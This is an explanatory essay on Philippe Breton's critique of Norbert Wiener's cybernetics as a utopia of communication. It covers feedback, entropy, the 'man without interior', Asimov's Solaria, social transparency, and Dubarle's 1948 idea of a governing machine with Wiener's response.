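# Philippe Breton's "L'utopie de la communication" (1992) and its reading of Norbert Wiener

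## Breton's book and the science it discusses

*L'utopie de la communication* (1992) is a 151-page essay by the French sociologist Philippe Breton on why communication came to matter so much in Western societies after the Second World War. Breton traces the change to the American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), the founder of cybernetics, the science of control and communication in animals and machines. In Breton's view, Wiener's science came with the utopian belief that messages can by themselves produce a good society if they flow freely enough. The subtitle, *l'émergence de "l'homme sans intérieur"*, refers to the person who would live in that society, a "man without interior" who consists entirely of exchanges with others.

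### The author and the book

Breton, born in 1951, worked in Strasbourg as a researcher for the CNRS, the French national centre for scientific research. He came to Wiener through the study of computers. His first book, a history of computing called *Une histoire de l'informatique* (1987), deals less with technical innovations than with the social and political views of the people who made the field. David Bade, Breton's English translator, recalls in *Philippe Breton* that the historian I. Bernard Cohen reviewed the book coldly because he wanted it to cover the innovations. Breton also wrote *La tribu informatique* (1990), an anthropological study of early computer users. Like these books, his essay on Wiener treats a technical field as a body of beliefs.

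Its more direct source is *L'explosion de la communication* (1989), subtitled "the birth of a new ideology", which Breton wrote with the Quebec scholar Serge Proulx. The 286-page survey runs from Sumerian cuneiform to the computer. Saint-Jean (1989), in *Philippe Breton et Serge Proulx, L'Explosion de la communication*, singles out their parallel between writing and computing, which both began as aids to calculation and soon came to carry ideas. In Breton and Proulx's account, digital techniques bring the media, telecommunications and computing together after 1950, and this union leads to the conviction that societies depend on information and communication for their organisation and even their survival.

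The survey described how this had happened. In *Philippe Breton, L'Utopie de la communication*, a review for the journal *Hermès*, Semir Badir (1994) writes that Breton wanted to explain why in the 1992 essay. Badir adds that Breton gives his answer in the introduction and uses the rest of the book to support it, so readers should expect an argued judgement more than a piece of research. The publisher, La Découverte, reprinted the essay in 1993 and published paperbacks in 1997 and 2004.

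In the first of the book's three parts, Breton explains how communication became a value at the end of the war. In the second, he describes the utopia, with its new kind of person and its ideal of a society without secrets. The third covers harmful effects. Breton argues that as people talk more about communicating, they focus on how messages are sent and neglect their content. All messages come to seem equivalent, and everything becomes open to argument. People disoriented by this relativism then look for something firm, and they find it in ideologies of exclusion, which offer simple values and a stable picture of society. A programme that promised tolerance thus ends up encouraging intolerance. Breton also points to a new solitude among those who fall outside the networks.

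Badir finds the book persuasive but objects that it explains opposite things. Breton maintains that modern people no longer act from conviction, and also that they flock to movements built on simple convictions. The two claims may be compatible, since people without convictions may be especially drawn to simple ones. But being a man without interior would then be a temporary condition, and Breton would need to explain when it ends and for whom.

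In a remark that Badir quotes from the opening pages, Breton thinks cybernetics may be the first modern science that claims to contain its theory and its practice, the consequences of its use, and its own ethics. Whether that is fair depends on a few technical ideas in cybernetics.

### Feedback

Wiener arrived at the first of them while working on anti-aircraft guns during the war. He and Julian Bigelow tried to predict where an aeroplane would be by the time a shell reached it. Because the problem included a human gunner and a human pilot, they had to describe human action in terms that would also fit machinery. Wiener (1948) recounts in *Cybernetics* that they settled on feedback, which means using the result of an action to correct the next one.

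A thermostat is a simple example of feedback. If it is set to 20 degrees, it switches the boiler on when the room falls below 20 and off when the room rises above 20. The boiler changes the room's temperature, and the new reading determines what the boiler does next. Engineers call this feedback negative because the correction opposes the departure from the target. Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, gives the example of a lift, whose outer door should open only when the lift has actually arrived. If an order for the lift to arrive were enough to open the door, a passenger might step into an empty shaft.

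The algebra in *Cybernetics* shows how feedback keeps a machine's output close to what its operator ordered, even when the load changes. An order X goes into a machine whose motor multiplies its input by a factor A. The machine multiplies its own output by a factor λ and subtracts the result from the order, so its output is X · A/(1 + λA). With λ = 1 and A = 100, the output is 0.990 X. If cold grease halves A to 50, the output falls only to 0.980 X, whereas without feedback it would have dropped by half.

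When a machine corrects an error too strongly and too late, it overshoots, then overshoots further the other way, and eventually shakes itself to pieces. Wiener and Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any illness had a similar effect on people. He immediately described "purpose tremor", which affects some patients with an injured cerebellum and makes a hand reaching for a pencil swing back and forth past it. Wiener took this as strong confirmation that feedback governs "at least some voluntary activity". The qualification was appropriate, since this evidence came from only one illness.

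A description in terms of feedback is interesting for Breton's purposes because it requires so little. It needs only a target, a measurement and a correction, and it fits a boiler or a person's hand equally well, without any reference to what the person feels.

Wiener and his colleagues named cybernetics only in the summer of 1947, after the Greek word for steersman. In his Namur talk in *Les autoroutes de données*, Breton (1996) dates the field's invention to between 1942 and 1948 and says that Wiener was already proposing in 1942 to reorganise society around communication. The 1942 event that Wiener records is a New York meeting on a physiological subject, inhibition in the nervous system, where Rosenblueth presented their joint ideas on feedback. Breton offers no evidence in the talk for a social programme that early.

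### Information and entropy

Information in Wiener's sense measures how much uncertainty a message removes, whatever the message means. The usual formula is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible message and Σ is an instruction to add up the terms. The unit is the bit, a single choice between two equally likely alternatives. For a fair coin each side has a probability of ½, and log₂ ½ is −1, so H = ½ + ½ = 1 bit per toss. Now take a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. Heads contributes 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.014, and tails contributes 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.066. The total is roughly 0.08 bits. Watching such a coin teaches an observer almost nothing, although the rare tails comes as a real surprise. A coin that always landed heads would yield zero, and Wiener makes the same point about the telegraph: if only one message is possible, the cheapest course is to send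 none.

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener explains informally that the more probable a message is, the less information it gives, so clichés illuminate less than great poems. But by the formula for information, a string of random letters carries more information than any poem, because it is less probable. Wiener's example moves from probability to meaning without acknowledging the change.

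Wiener's choice of sign makes such steps easier. Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories who reached the same measure at about the same time, called H entropy, the physicists' word for disorder, and used it to measure the uncertainty that a message will remove. Wiener leaves out the minus sign and describes his quantity as the negative of entropy, a measure of the order that remains once the uncertainty has gone. Suppose someone knows only that a number lies between 0 and 1, and a measurement then narrows it to an interval one eighth as wide. Wiener's formula gives −log₂ (1/8) = 3 bits of information. By Shannon's convention, the entropy has fallen by the same 3 bits.

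The difference between Shannon's and Wiener's usage is only a matter of convention for an engineer, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to draw a social lesson. In Shannon's usage, a source of pure gibberish has the highest entropy and produces the most information per letter, which gives little reason to treat information as another name for order. Wiener, by contrast, defines information as the opposite of disorder.

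The physics behind this is the second law of thermodynamics. A closed system drifts from orderly states, which are improbable, towards disorderly ones, which are probable. Wiener explains the role of information through a thought experiment by the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell. A tiny "demon" guards the doors of a container of gas and lets fast molecules out through one door and slow ones through the other. One side grows hot and the other cold, and the difference could drive an engine. The demon appears to violate the second law just by knowing which molecules are fast. But it needs light to see them, and in a sealed container the light and the gas settle into equilibrium, after which the demon can no longer see the molecules. It can continue only if light comes in from outside, as sunlight reaches the earth.

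So information can reduce disorder, but only in some places and for a time. Wiener calls these places enclaves, and he counts both living things and machines among them. He means only that both can hold back entropy locally, not that the physical, chemical or spiritual processes of life are the same as those of a machine. In the long run he expects the whole universe to run down.

In the Namur talk, Breton presents Wiener as convinced that entropy threatens the world and that only developing information and communication can bring some order to it. Wiener certainly set information against entropy, but it is less clear that he saw communication as the remedy, because in his theory messages decay too. He states as a mathematical result that no operation on a message can add information on average, and he treats this as the second law of thermodynamics at work in communication engineering. Orders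 and reports tend to lose information on the way. Nothing in the physics implies that a society with more messages will be more orderly.

### Homeostasis in a society

Homeostasis is the ability of a body to keep itself stable through feedback, as when it holds its temperature steady in hot and cold weather. Wiener extends the idea to groups. In the last chapter of the original *Cybernetics*, he observes that a beehive acts as a unit even though all its nervous tissue belongs to individual bees, so the explanation must lie in communication between them. On this view, a community extends only as far as information travels effectively. Wiener proposes measuring a group's autonomy by comparing the number of decisions that enter it from outside with the number its members make within it.

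In a homeostatic society, such communication would correct excesses. Wiener's example is the small country community. If a man there habitually takes advantage of his neighbours, they show their disapproval until he finds it so oppressive that he leaves.

Large societies do much worse, and Wiener was surprised by how few effective homeostatic processes they have. He rejects the popular American belief that free competition is one. Using John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of games, he argues that when many players each pursue their own interest, coalitions form and then collapse through betrayal, and no stable result emerges. "There is no homeostasis whatever," he concludes. He considers control of the means of communication the most effective of all the forces that work against stability, because newspapers and radio, which ought to help a society correct itself, belong to people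 preoccupied with money and power. Homeostasis in Wiener's book is therefore a standard that modern societies fail to meet, which makes it an awkward foundation for a utopia, though a utopian might well start from the same complaint.

### Wiener's two books

Breton bases his case on two of Wiener's books. A Paris publisher first issued *Cybernetics* in 1948, in English, and much of it is mathematics. Wiener wrote *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) for readers without the mathematics, and revised it in 1954. In 1950 he offered the book as a protest against "this inhuman use of human beings", by which he meant organisations where all orders come from above and none return. The 1954 version starts from the physics of probability, and Steve Heims, in his introduction to the 1989 reprint, describes it as more philosophical and less political, with most of the closing criticism of America gone.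 The 2014 French edition, *Cybernétique et société*, translates the milder 1954 text.

The sentence that matters most to Breton comes near the start of the 1954 text, where Wiener argues that we can understand a society only by studying its messages and its means of sending them. Wiener adds that messages between people and machines, and between machines, will play an ever larger part. At Namur, Breton told his audience a stronger version, attributing to Wiener the statement that the messages circulating within a society contain the whole of it. Breton suggested this statement as an inscription for the "information highways", as people then called the coming computer networks.

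Wiener tells a student of society what to examine, whereas Breton's version is a claim about what society is made of. A few pages later, Wiener describes communications in society as "the cement which binds its fabric together", a metaphor that presupposes something else to bind. However, in the last pages of the 1950 edition he calls communication "the central phenomenon of society", which is much closer to Breton's reading.

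## How war made communication a value, and the "man without interior"

In the *Hermès* reviewer's summary, Breton gives three reasons why the West was ready, after 1945, to put communication at the centre of social life. The mass killing that had just ended explains why people wanted a new value, Wiener's theory explains where they found it, and the new machines explain why it seemed believable.

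### Three causes

In that summary, Breton holds that the barbarity of the war shook the values Europe had inherited from nineteenth-century positivism. He groups the genocide of the Jews with that of the American Indians, Hiroshima and the Soviet camps. To him, these seem to have been possible only because the perpetrators hid them. If concealment made the killing possible, openness seems to protect against its return. Breton therefore calls communication a "post-traumatic" value that disqualifies all secrecy.

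Some atrocities on the list fit Breton's argument poorly. The destruction of the American Indians happened too long before 1945 to explain a change of values then. The Hiroshima bomb was made in secret, but President Truman announced its use within a day. Still, the argument requires only that people after the war believed the atrocities had concealment in common. Evidence for that would have to come from what people wrote and said at the time, not from the list.

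Breton's second cause, which helped turn a wish for openness into a doctrine, is Wiener's theory. It offered general laws of communication and, with them, the prospect of controlling it. Breton's remark on page 16 about a science that claims to contain its own ethics relates to this second cause.

Wiener's chapter on law is a good test of that remark. He uses the vocabulary of cybernetics to define law as ethical control applied to communication, but he takes his standard of justice from the French Revolution: liberty, equality and fraternity. He doubts that any conception of justice has a higher sanction than the moral code of the people who hold it, and he presents his own as that of a liberal in the Western tradition.

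The reviewer also has Breton placing the theory in 1942, which is a fair date for the idea of describing people and machines in the same terms but early for a general theory of communication. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), an interview with the historian Peter Galison, traces the work to September 1940, when Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, to offer his services. Wiener spent the next few years on his anti-aircraft predictor. He and his colleagues published their definition of purpose in 1943, and the name "cybernetics" and the book came later still.

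The theory also came before the trauma. In 1942, three years before Hiroshima, Wiener was trying to help gunners shoot down bombers, so his theory grew out of the war effort rather than horror at the war. Breton's argument can still hold, since he needs the trauma only to explain why people welcomed the theory.

The third cause Breton gives is the rapid spread of new communication techniques, which gave the value concrete credibility and excited popularisers, prophets and novelists. Speaking about the information highways, he describes this as a general pattern, in which people attribute too much meaning and power to each new technique when it first appears. In *À propos du « monde solaire » d'Asimov*, Breton (2000) calls it naive to think that the machines caused the change, because individualism was advancing well before 1945. He also says that the only real computer network of the 1950s,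 the American air-defence system SAGE, was a military secret that the public knew nothing about. If so, most people first encountered the networked society in fiction.

### Describing a person from outside

The "man without interior" comes from the way Wiener handled the enemy pilot, whom nobody on the ground could see or question. As Najafi and Galison explain, radar followed the plane for some tens of seconds, and the predictor built a statistical picture from its movements alone. If the plane rocked from side to side every two seconds, it made no difference whether the cause was a design fault, a clumsy pilot or a gust of wind. Engineers call a system a black box when they study its inputs and outputs and ignore what happens inside.

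Wiener then described his own side's gunner in the same terms, although someone could have asked the gunner what he was thinking. The 1943 paper went further and called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final state in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. A torpedo that keeps correcting its course towards a ship has an intention in the same sense as a man who keeps correcting his course until he gets through a narrow door. In November 1944 the psychologist Edwin Boring approached Wiener about other mental states and gave him a list of fourteen psychological properties to reproduce with circuits.

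The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that the definition covers almost anything. A clock that happens to break down at midnight on New Year's Eve also ends in a definite relation to an event. Wiener and a colleague accepted that even a weighted roulette wheel is purposeful, but they classed it as passive and a guided missile as active. They insisted that humans do not differ from machines "as objects of scientific enquiry".

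Breton's new man, *homo communicans*, is a being that consists entirely of its exchanges with its surroundings. This definition leaves out ancestry and skin colour, because they are not exchanges. It also leaves out what the being is made of, so a machine that exchanges the same messages fits the same description. It excludes the soul as well, and any thought that never affects what the being does.

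*Clairvoyance et vacuité*, by the literary scholar Paul Grundy (2011), quotes the 1997 edition of the book on why anyone would want a "man without interior". Breton sees two operations. One detaches people from their biological bodies, to destroy the basis of racism, and the other makes them social beings. For Breton, the result is the most universal human being yet constructed, and the inner self becomes metaphysics at best and an illusion at worst. The appeal after 1945 is easy to understand, since people who consist of their exchanges can't be divided by purity of blood. But Wiener never mentions racism in his own chapter on personal identity, so the motive is Breton's inference. The new standard also excludes some people, since someone left unable to communicate by illness would count for less under it than under the old idea of a soul.

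The weak step in this argument is the move from leaving something out to denying that it exists. A scale measures only the weight of a child or a sack of flour, but nobody concludes that the two are the same. In the 1961 preface to *Cybernetics*, Wiener defines a black box as apparatus whose structure the engineer does not necessarily know. He then describes how to build a second device that behaves identically "even though its internal structure may be vastly different". Wiener therefore recognized that identical exchanges do not imply identical interiors.

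On intention, however, Wiener does seem to have taken the further step, and here Breton's description is close to accurate. According to Najafi and Galison, Wiener thought mental states were metaphysical mumbo jumbo, and by 1950 he held that human intention simply is self-regulation of the kind machines have.

### What Breton thinks is lost

Breton's objection to this picture rests on a history of the inner self, which he sketches in the 2000 article. He defines individualism as perceiving oneself as separate from others in certain essential respects. It replaced what the anthropologist Louis Dumont called a holist perception, in which people saw themselves as wholly bound to a society. Breton places the change in Hellenistic Greece, where people practised individual reasoning and citizens addressed one another as democratic orators. The new perception gradually took shape through a metaphor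 of what Breton calls interiority, a consciousness deep inside each person that belongs to that person alone.

Breton traces the metaphor of an inner self to several practices. Orators trained their memories with their own techniques, so they no longer depended on shared songs and myths. The Stoics found that people can control their representations, the mind's pictures of things, and hold them apart from immediate reality. Christianity then divided the person into a social self and an inner being "alone with God", and Augustine's influence preserved this view for centuries. Breton even counts Freud's unconscious as a late descendant. His chronology is loose at the start, since the democratic orator belongs more to classical Athens than to the Hellenistic kingdoms that followed, but little in the later steps depends on it.

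In Breton's history, interiority is unrelated to selfishness. The ancients valued wisdom, a personal search for happiness that took account of the community, and virtue, which meant putting the city's interest before one's own. In the twentieth century, Breton argues, Marxist collectivism attacked the individual subject but failed to overthrow it, while liberalism weakened the idea of society by leaving regulation to free exchanges between free individuals. Cybernetics arrived at that moment, and the idea of the inner self began to weaken too.

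Breton calls interiority a metaphor, so his complaint is that people have stopped using it to understand themselves, not that they have stopped having private thoughts. He cites the psychologist Sherry Turkle, who observed that North Americans were replacing Freud's unconscious with metaphors taken from information processing. This is the right kind of evidence, but a change of metaphor in one country does not show that a new kind of human being has appeared. Breton's position is also awkward, because if the inner self began as a metaphor, the utopians who call it a story are partly right, and he has to defend it for what it does for people and societies.

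### Persons as patterns

Wiener comes closest to the man without interior in the chapter "Organization as the Message". He warns that the chapter contains an element of fantasy, and in it he uses the metaphor of the organism as a message. Food and air become part of the body and then leave it, so its matter is always changing, while homeostasis maintains its pattern. "We are not stuff that abides, but patterns that perpetuate themselves," he writes, and he compares the body's individuality to that of a flame rather than a stone.

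If a person is a pattern, then in principle a person can be sent as a message. Wiener imagines an instrument that reads the whole pattern of a human body, including the brain's memories and connections, and a receiver that rebuilds it from new matter, so that body and mind continue. The hereditary message in a germ cell alone is longer than the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* in dots and dashes, and a probe that scanned the whole body would tend to destroy tissue as it passed through. These obstacles are enormous, but Wiener considers them technical and calls the idea itself "highly plausible". He uses it to show that communication means transmitting messages, and that moving matter is only one way to do this.

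A person sent by telegraph would hardly be without an interior, because the message would have to include their memories for the same person to arrive. Wiener locates the individuality of a mind in its memories and in its continued development along lines already laid down, and Breton counts memory among the things that create interiority. Elsewhere in the book, Wiener refers to "man's inner life". He also notes that a person who answers him sends information "primarily accessible to him and not to me", which is close to saying that people have an inside.

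Wiener does give up the idea that this inside can belong to only one person. He sees no inconsistency in an individual who forks into two, with the same past and increasingly different futures, and he suggests that this could happen to a mind without any split in the body. He concludes that the mental identity required by the Church's view of the soul does not exist in any absolute sense. This conflicts with Breton's view of interiority as a consciousness that belongs to one person alone. But the conflict is about whether the inner life is private and indivisible, while the phrase "man without interior" suggests that Wiener had emptied it.

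Another passage supports Breton's reading better. Wiener writes that giving an order to a machine is essentially no different from giving one to a person, since in both cases he is aware of the order going out and of a signal of compliance coming back. He does not deny that the person has a mind, but managers who thought about their staff only in this way would have no reason to ask what they thought or felt.

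### Two devils

According to Breton, Wiener equated the devil with entropy, which Breton glosses as noise, disorder, disorganisation and violence. Breton connects this with an American tendency to regard every form of conflict as Evil. He also says the ideal of cybernetics drew its strength from North American traits including Manichaeism, the ancient religion in which good and evil are two independent powers at war.

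Wiener does talk about a devil, but he distinguishes two kinds and explicitly calls nature's tendency to entropy Augustinian. A Manichaean devil is an opponent who wants to win, and who will bluff, hide his policy and change it when anyone begins to work it out. An Augustinian devil is "not a power in itself, but the measure of our own weakness". It may take great effort to uncover, but it will not then change its behaviour to confuse us. A chess player faces the first kind and is punished for every mistake, while a physicist faces the second and can be judged by his best moments.

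The difference affects what people do. They try to create order where it is missing, but if they face an enemy, they look for someone to defeat. Wiener blames the Manichaean attitude for crusades and witch-hunts, and names Lavrenti Beria, Stalin's police chief, alongside Senator Joseph McCarthy. Breton is therefore right about the word but wrong about the doctrine, and he added "violence" himself. The dispute is odd because Wiener's authority on evil is Augustine, whom Breton credits with establishing the inner self.

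Breton could reply that Wiener admits the Augustinian position is difficult to maintain and tends, under slight pressure, to turn into a covert Manichaeism. Wiener's less careful readers may have adopted that view. Breton would then have a case against them, though he would have to identify them.

### Solaria

Breton's main illustration of where all this leads is Solaria, a planet in Isaac Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun* (1957), where Elijah Baley, a detective from Earth, goes to investigate a murder. Solaria has no cities. Its people live alone on vast estates, surrounded by robots, and constantly visit one another as three-dimensional images, which they call "viewing". Being in the same room, which they call "seeing", is taboo. In the passages Breton quotes, one Solarian tries to put up with a visitor's physical presence but cannot bear the thought that they are breathing each other's air.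 Doctors examine patients by image where they can. Nakedness on a screen does not matter, because it is only viewing. Children still have to grow up in groups at first, but one scientist hopes to shorten this "tribal" stage until, in three thousand years, infants take to viewing at once.

Breton places all this within Wiener's way of thinking, which equates communication with the social bond. This reading has some support in Wiener, who describes an architect in Europe supervising a building in America through plans and photographs sent by facsimile, and remarks that to see and command the whole world is almost the same as being everywhere. The Solarians would disagree with him, since one of them tells Baley that viewing and seeing are as different as white and black. They evidently think presence matters a great deal, because they communicate in order to avoid it.

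Breton says the purpose of so much separation is to abolish violence, since people who never meet cannot fight. He calls this outlook "desynchronising interactive individualism". Each individual is sovereign over a private territory and makes almost no decisions jointly with others. Individuals interact with other people only when they want to and in a form they control. They are separate from one another, as the old individual was, but have lost the old individual's inner self and duty to the common interest.

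The desynchronising part of the term means that people no longer need to do anything at the same time. Breton relies on Nicholas Negroponte, the director of MIT's Media Lab, who imagined a newspaper with a print run of one, in which a software agent mixes the headlines with news of the reader's own acquaintances and appointments. Breton objects that such a reader never comes across anything unexpected. Solaria is a poor example of desynchronisation because viewing is live, and Breton concedes that the theme is barely present in the novel. Bill Gates, whom he also quotes, is no better an example, because he and a girlfriend in another city deliberately did things at the same time. Gates recalled "going to the cinema" with her by choosing a film that was showing at the same hour in both places and talking to her by phone on the way there and back.

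Breton's commentary also passes over the murder. Grundy makes it central, because the killer succeeds by manipulating the information networks on a planet supposedly free of violence. A robot that attacks Baley has reference data describing Earth people as inferior and disease-carrying. Baley reports that the Solarians' strengths, including their robots and sparse population, are also their weaknesses, and that most of the reasons for living have disappeared. Grundy reads Asimov as a critic of the utopia. Breton partly agrees, since he grants that Asimov wanted readers to think about how people should use such machines. But he then treats the Solarians' horror of contact as the founding principle of a real ideology, and a novel that invents a belief in order to criticise it is weak evidence that anyone holds it.

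The novel is better evidence that the idea was in circulation. By 1957 an American writer could imagine a society whose members communicated through a network, expect readers to follow him, and work out consequences an essayist might miss, such as disgust at another person's breath. But the novel doesn't show that networks would produce such people. Asimov also gave the Solarians robots, enormous estates and a fear of infection, so nobody can tell how much of their isolation comes from the way they communicate.

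Breton goes further and claims that science fiction fed the imagination of the Internet's creators and serves as a guide to action. He cites surveys that found it was the most widely read genre in the computing world. But those surveys only measured what programmers read, and many people read about a society like Solaria without wanting to live in it.

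## A society without secrets, and machines in place of human judgement

In Breton's account, the utopia turns the openness that people wanted after the war into a rule for everyone. He calls this social transparency and, in a passage that Badir quotes, places it at the base of every utopian project. Communication makes people transparent to society and society transparent to people. The modern media then justify their expansion on the principle that nothing, anywhere, must ever remain secret again.

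### Openness in two directions

Whether transparency protects people depends on who has to be open. Citizens gain some power over officials when a ministry must publish its files, but they give power to whoever collects the information when they must disclose their own lives. The utopia treats these demands as inseparable, but it is easy to accept one and refuse the other. Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of the French school for senior civil servants, did so in *Le Monde* in October 1980. He wrote that the average French person was already on file two hundred times. He thought citizens needed access to administrative documents and also a right to keep their private lives secret. His article is reprinted in *Règne machinal* (2021), a collection by Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French group hostile to the computerised control of society.

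Breton's evidence that anyone wanted total openness comes mainly from computer hackers. At Namur, he described hackers who broke into networks and damaged only the security barriers, because they believed that communication is a right and that no barrier should obstruct transparency. He added that Steve Jobs, before launching the Macintosh, went door to door selling a device for making free telephone calls, out of the same ideology rather than for money. The fact that Jobs charged for the device weakens this claim. The hackers' demand is also narrower than the utopia, since people can want every network open without wanting their own lives open.

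In his article on Asimov, Breton ties transparency to a political programme. He writes that Wiener's society of communication requires the traditional regulating institutions, beginning with the state, to break up so that communication networks can replace them. He calls this vision libertarian and says Wiener explicitly directed it against liberalism, fascism and the "churches". He uses Asimov's Solaria to illustrate the result. Because its people share no territory, they have hardly anything to decide together, and collective government loses most of its purpose.

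Wiener did argue that a society's welfare depends on sound channels of communication. But that is a reason to protect the channels, and people usually rely on laws and courts to do that. Wiener takes both for granted in his chapter on law, where he worries that criminals exploit the gaps between legal rules.

Breton's criticism applies better to the politicians and promoters of the 1990s. In January 1994, US Vice-President Al Gore promised that the new networks would entertain, inform, educate, promote democracy, save lives and create jobs. Breton replies that such promises confuse what is useful with what is just. People who expect engineers to change society stop asking politicians to do it, so modern-sounding talk has a conservative effect. This argument works whether or not the idea came from Wiener, although Gore, as a vice-president promoting networks, was clearly not waiting for the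 state to disappear.

Breton also doubts that people learn more when they get information directly from the source. During the Zapatista rising in Mexico, he says, academics around the world passed on Internet messages about massacres and torture by the army, but journalists who later reached the area found no trace of what the messages described. He cites no report for this, so it is weak evidence about Mexico. His general point is still reasonable, because rumours spread through an open channel as easily as facts, and somebody has to check them.

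### What Wiener had against secrecy

Wiener devoted a chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings* to secrecy, in which he criticized Senator McCarthy's campaign and the "blind and excessive classification of military information". He compared the mood in America to that of Renaissance Venice, where the state had emigrant craftsmen assassinated to protect its trade secrets.

Wiener argues mainly on practical grounds. Information loses value as the world changes, so a country is safer if it keeps learning than if it keeps what it already knows secret. "There is no Maginot Line of the brain," he writes, referring to the fortifications that failed to protect France in 1940. During the war, an equation of a type he had helped to solve came up in three unrelated military projects. Secrecy rules kept the teams apart, so each had to find the solution for itself, and they lost between six months and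 a year, probably more. Wiener thought an enemy would have had to make considerable use of the work to do as much damage as this delay.

He also thought that secrecy about nature cannot last, because a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already about halfway to finding it. The only secret about the atomic bomb that America might have kept was therefore that a bomb was possible, and America had revealed that.

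None of this applies to private life. A physicist in another country can rediscover a law of nature but not what a patient told a doctor, and keeping a diary private does not delay anyone's research. Wiener also accepts military secrecy when it justifies the delay it causes, whereas the utopia forbids all secrecy. He says a small unit in combat needs a cipher that an officer can read in about two minutes, and that it matters little if the enemy breaks it three hours later. He thinks diplomatic ciphers should be much harder to break.

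In *Cybernetics*, Wiener blamed the failings of the press on owners preoccupied with money and power. In the later book he adds the cost of presses, paper and syndicated material. Small journals had once given almost anyone a hearing, he argues, but newspapers now practised "the art of saying less and less to more and more". Film producers similarly looked for material that would offend few enough people to sell from coast to coast. The remedy would be more speakers with more to say, which would not require anyone to reveal private matters.

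Breton could still find some support in Wiener's village, where the neighbours' disapproval drives out a man who takes advantage of them. Their disapproval works only if they know what he has been doing, and people in such places often know a great deal about one another. Wiener admires the village's stability without mentioning the loss of privacy. Someone who tried to build a large society on the same principle would arrive at something like social transparency, but Wiener never proposes this.

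### The case for trusting machines

The utopia's argument for trusting machines is that human leaders produced the camps and Hiroshima, that computers reason more purely than people do, and that computers should therefore help to govern. In Badir's summary, Breton says that rationality is the model for the new society and that computers produce rationality in a pure, meaning transparent, state. The summary doesn't include the conclusion about government, and that conclusion requires further assumptions.

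The assumption that the disasters came from bad reasoning is doubtful, because purer reasoning helps people reach a goal but does not tell them which goal to choose. The physicists who built the atomic bomb reasoned extremely well, and a railway timetable can serve a death camp as efficiently as a holiday resort. Wiener makes the same distinction when he says America has plenty of "know-how" but lacks "know-what", the ability to decide what its purposes should be. His example is an engineer who bought an expensive player piano and turned out, within a week or two, to have no particular interest in the music.

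The word "transparent" also changes meaning. A calculation is transparent if someone can follow its steps, while a government is transparent if it lets people see what it is doing. A secret office could run a perfectly logical program. The air-defence system SAGE, for example, combined computers with military secrecy.

Wiener also did not think that a machine's reasoning would necessarily stay pure once it could learn. He distinguishes constraints, which a designer fixes permanently, from preferences, which experience can alter. If a designer lets a chess machine learn but doesn't build in the rules of chess as constraints, it may turn without notice into a machine for a different task. Poor opponents might also ruin it, as bad riders ruin a horse. Badir similarly objects that artificial intelligence is entirely a product of culture. He also wrote in 1994 that artificial intelligence had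 failed. Later progress has made that judgement out of date, but his objection about culture does not depend on it.

### Dubarle's governing machine

The idea of government by computer had already appeared in print in 1948. On 28 December, *Le Monde* published "Towards the governing machine", an article by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and theologian with a strong interest in logic. *Cybernetics* had come out only on 22 October, and *Time* had covered it just one day before Dubarle did (Triclot, *La machine à gouverner*, 2010). At the time, there were hardly any true computers anywhere, and almost certainly none in France.

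Dubarle starts with machines that engineers had built or could foresee, including a device that reads printed text aloud to the blind, a system for searching the world's libraries, an anti-aircraft predictor, an automatic office for postal cheques and a chess player. All of them gather information and process it to reach a result, which may be knowledge or a decision. He then asks why a machine should not do the same for a country. It could collect data on production and markets, add what is known about average human psychology, and calculate how events would probably develop. A larger version might cover every political decision of a state, or of a single government for the whole planet. He suggests that such a machine might one day make up for the obvious inadequacy of politicians and their usual methods, "for good or ill, who knows?"

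Dubarle uses von Neumann's theory of games to explain how the machine would govern without force. He treats politics and trade as games in which each player tries to anticipate the others. The machine would make the state the best-informed player in every game and the only one able to coordinate them all. A merchant who bet against the state's forecast would know far less than the state did about every other merchant. He could go along with the state's plan or face almost immediate ruin.

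Dubarle then explains that the machine is not coming soon because there is too much information to collect and process, and the predictions are unstable. Unlike the rules of chess, those of human affairs are incomplete and change over time, partly because people react to each result. Such forecasts fail easily, as Gallup's pollsters had just shown by wrongly predicting that Harry Truman would lose the American presidential election.

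Dubarle sees only two ways to make the predictions stable. Most of the players could be ignorant enough for skilled players to exploit them, perhaps with a method of paralysing their awareness. Or they could have enough goodwill to leave their decisions to a few players with arbitrary privileges. In both cases, the machine's predictions are reliable because people have become predictable. Dubarle fears a world state that uses deliberate injustice to secure the "statistical happiness of the masses", and he thinks any clear-sighted person would find such a state worse than hell. He recommends that the teams working on cybernetics recruit some serious anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher.

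Dubarle was not hostile to cybernetics. He joined the first French society for it in 1950, and that September he wrote in the journal *Esprit* that the means of governing scientifically barely existed yet and there was plenty of time to think about it. The journal's editor, Albert Béguin, took up the political warning instead and denounced technocrats who want to run societies by efficiency and statistics. Triclot also points out that the article helped the French imagine what computers were for. Louis Couffignal, who was designing the main French machine, modelled it on an office of human calculators, so the idea of a computer that administers things was already familiar there.

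### Wiener's answer

Wiener quotes Dubarle's article at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* and calls it "very penetrating". Wiener thinks the machine is far too crude to take control of humanity by itself, but he fears that a person or a group will use such machines "to increase their control over the rest of the human race". He adds that leaders might control people even without the machines, through political techniques as narrow and as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them.

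Wiener's reassurance in this answer applies to the machines of the early 1950s. He writes that their weakness "saves us so far" and that they cannot "yet" allow for the enormous range of human behaviour. He does not limit his warning about their owners to that period.

Wiener also says that machines could dominate only a society in the last stages of increasing entropy, with no statistical differences left between individuals. This is awkward for Breton, who presents Wiener as offering communication and its machines as a defence against entropy.

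Wiener then says that a kind of governing machine is already at work on both sides of the Cold War, in the form of officials who mechanically apply game theory to war, economic conflict and propaganda. He agrees with Dubarle that anthropologists and philosophers are needed, and says that those who want to control people must know why they want to. In *Has the cyber-world become a reality?*, Triclot lists the axioms of Wiener's politics, including the view that governing machines are an illusion.

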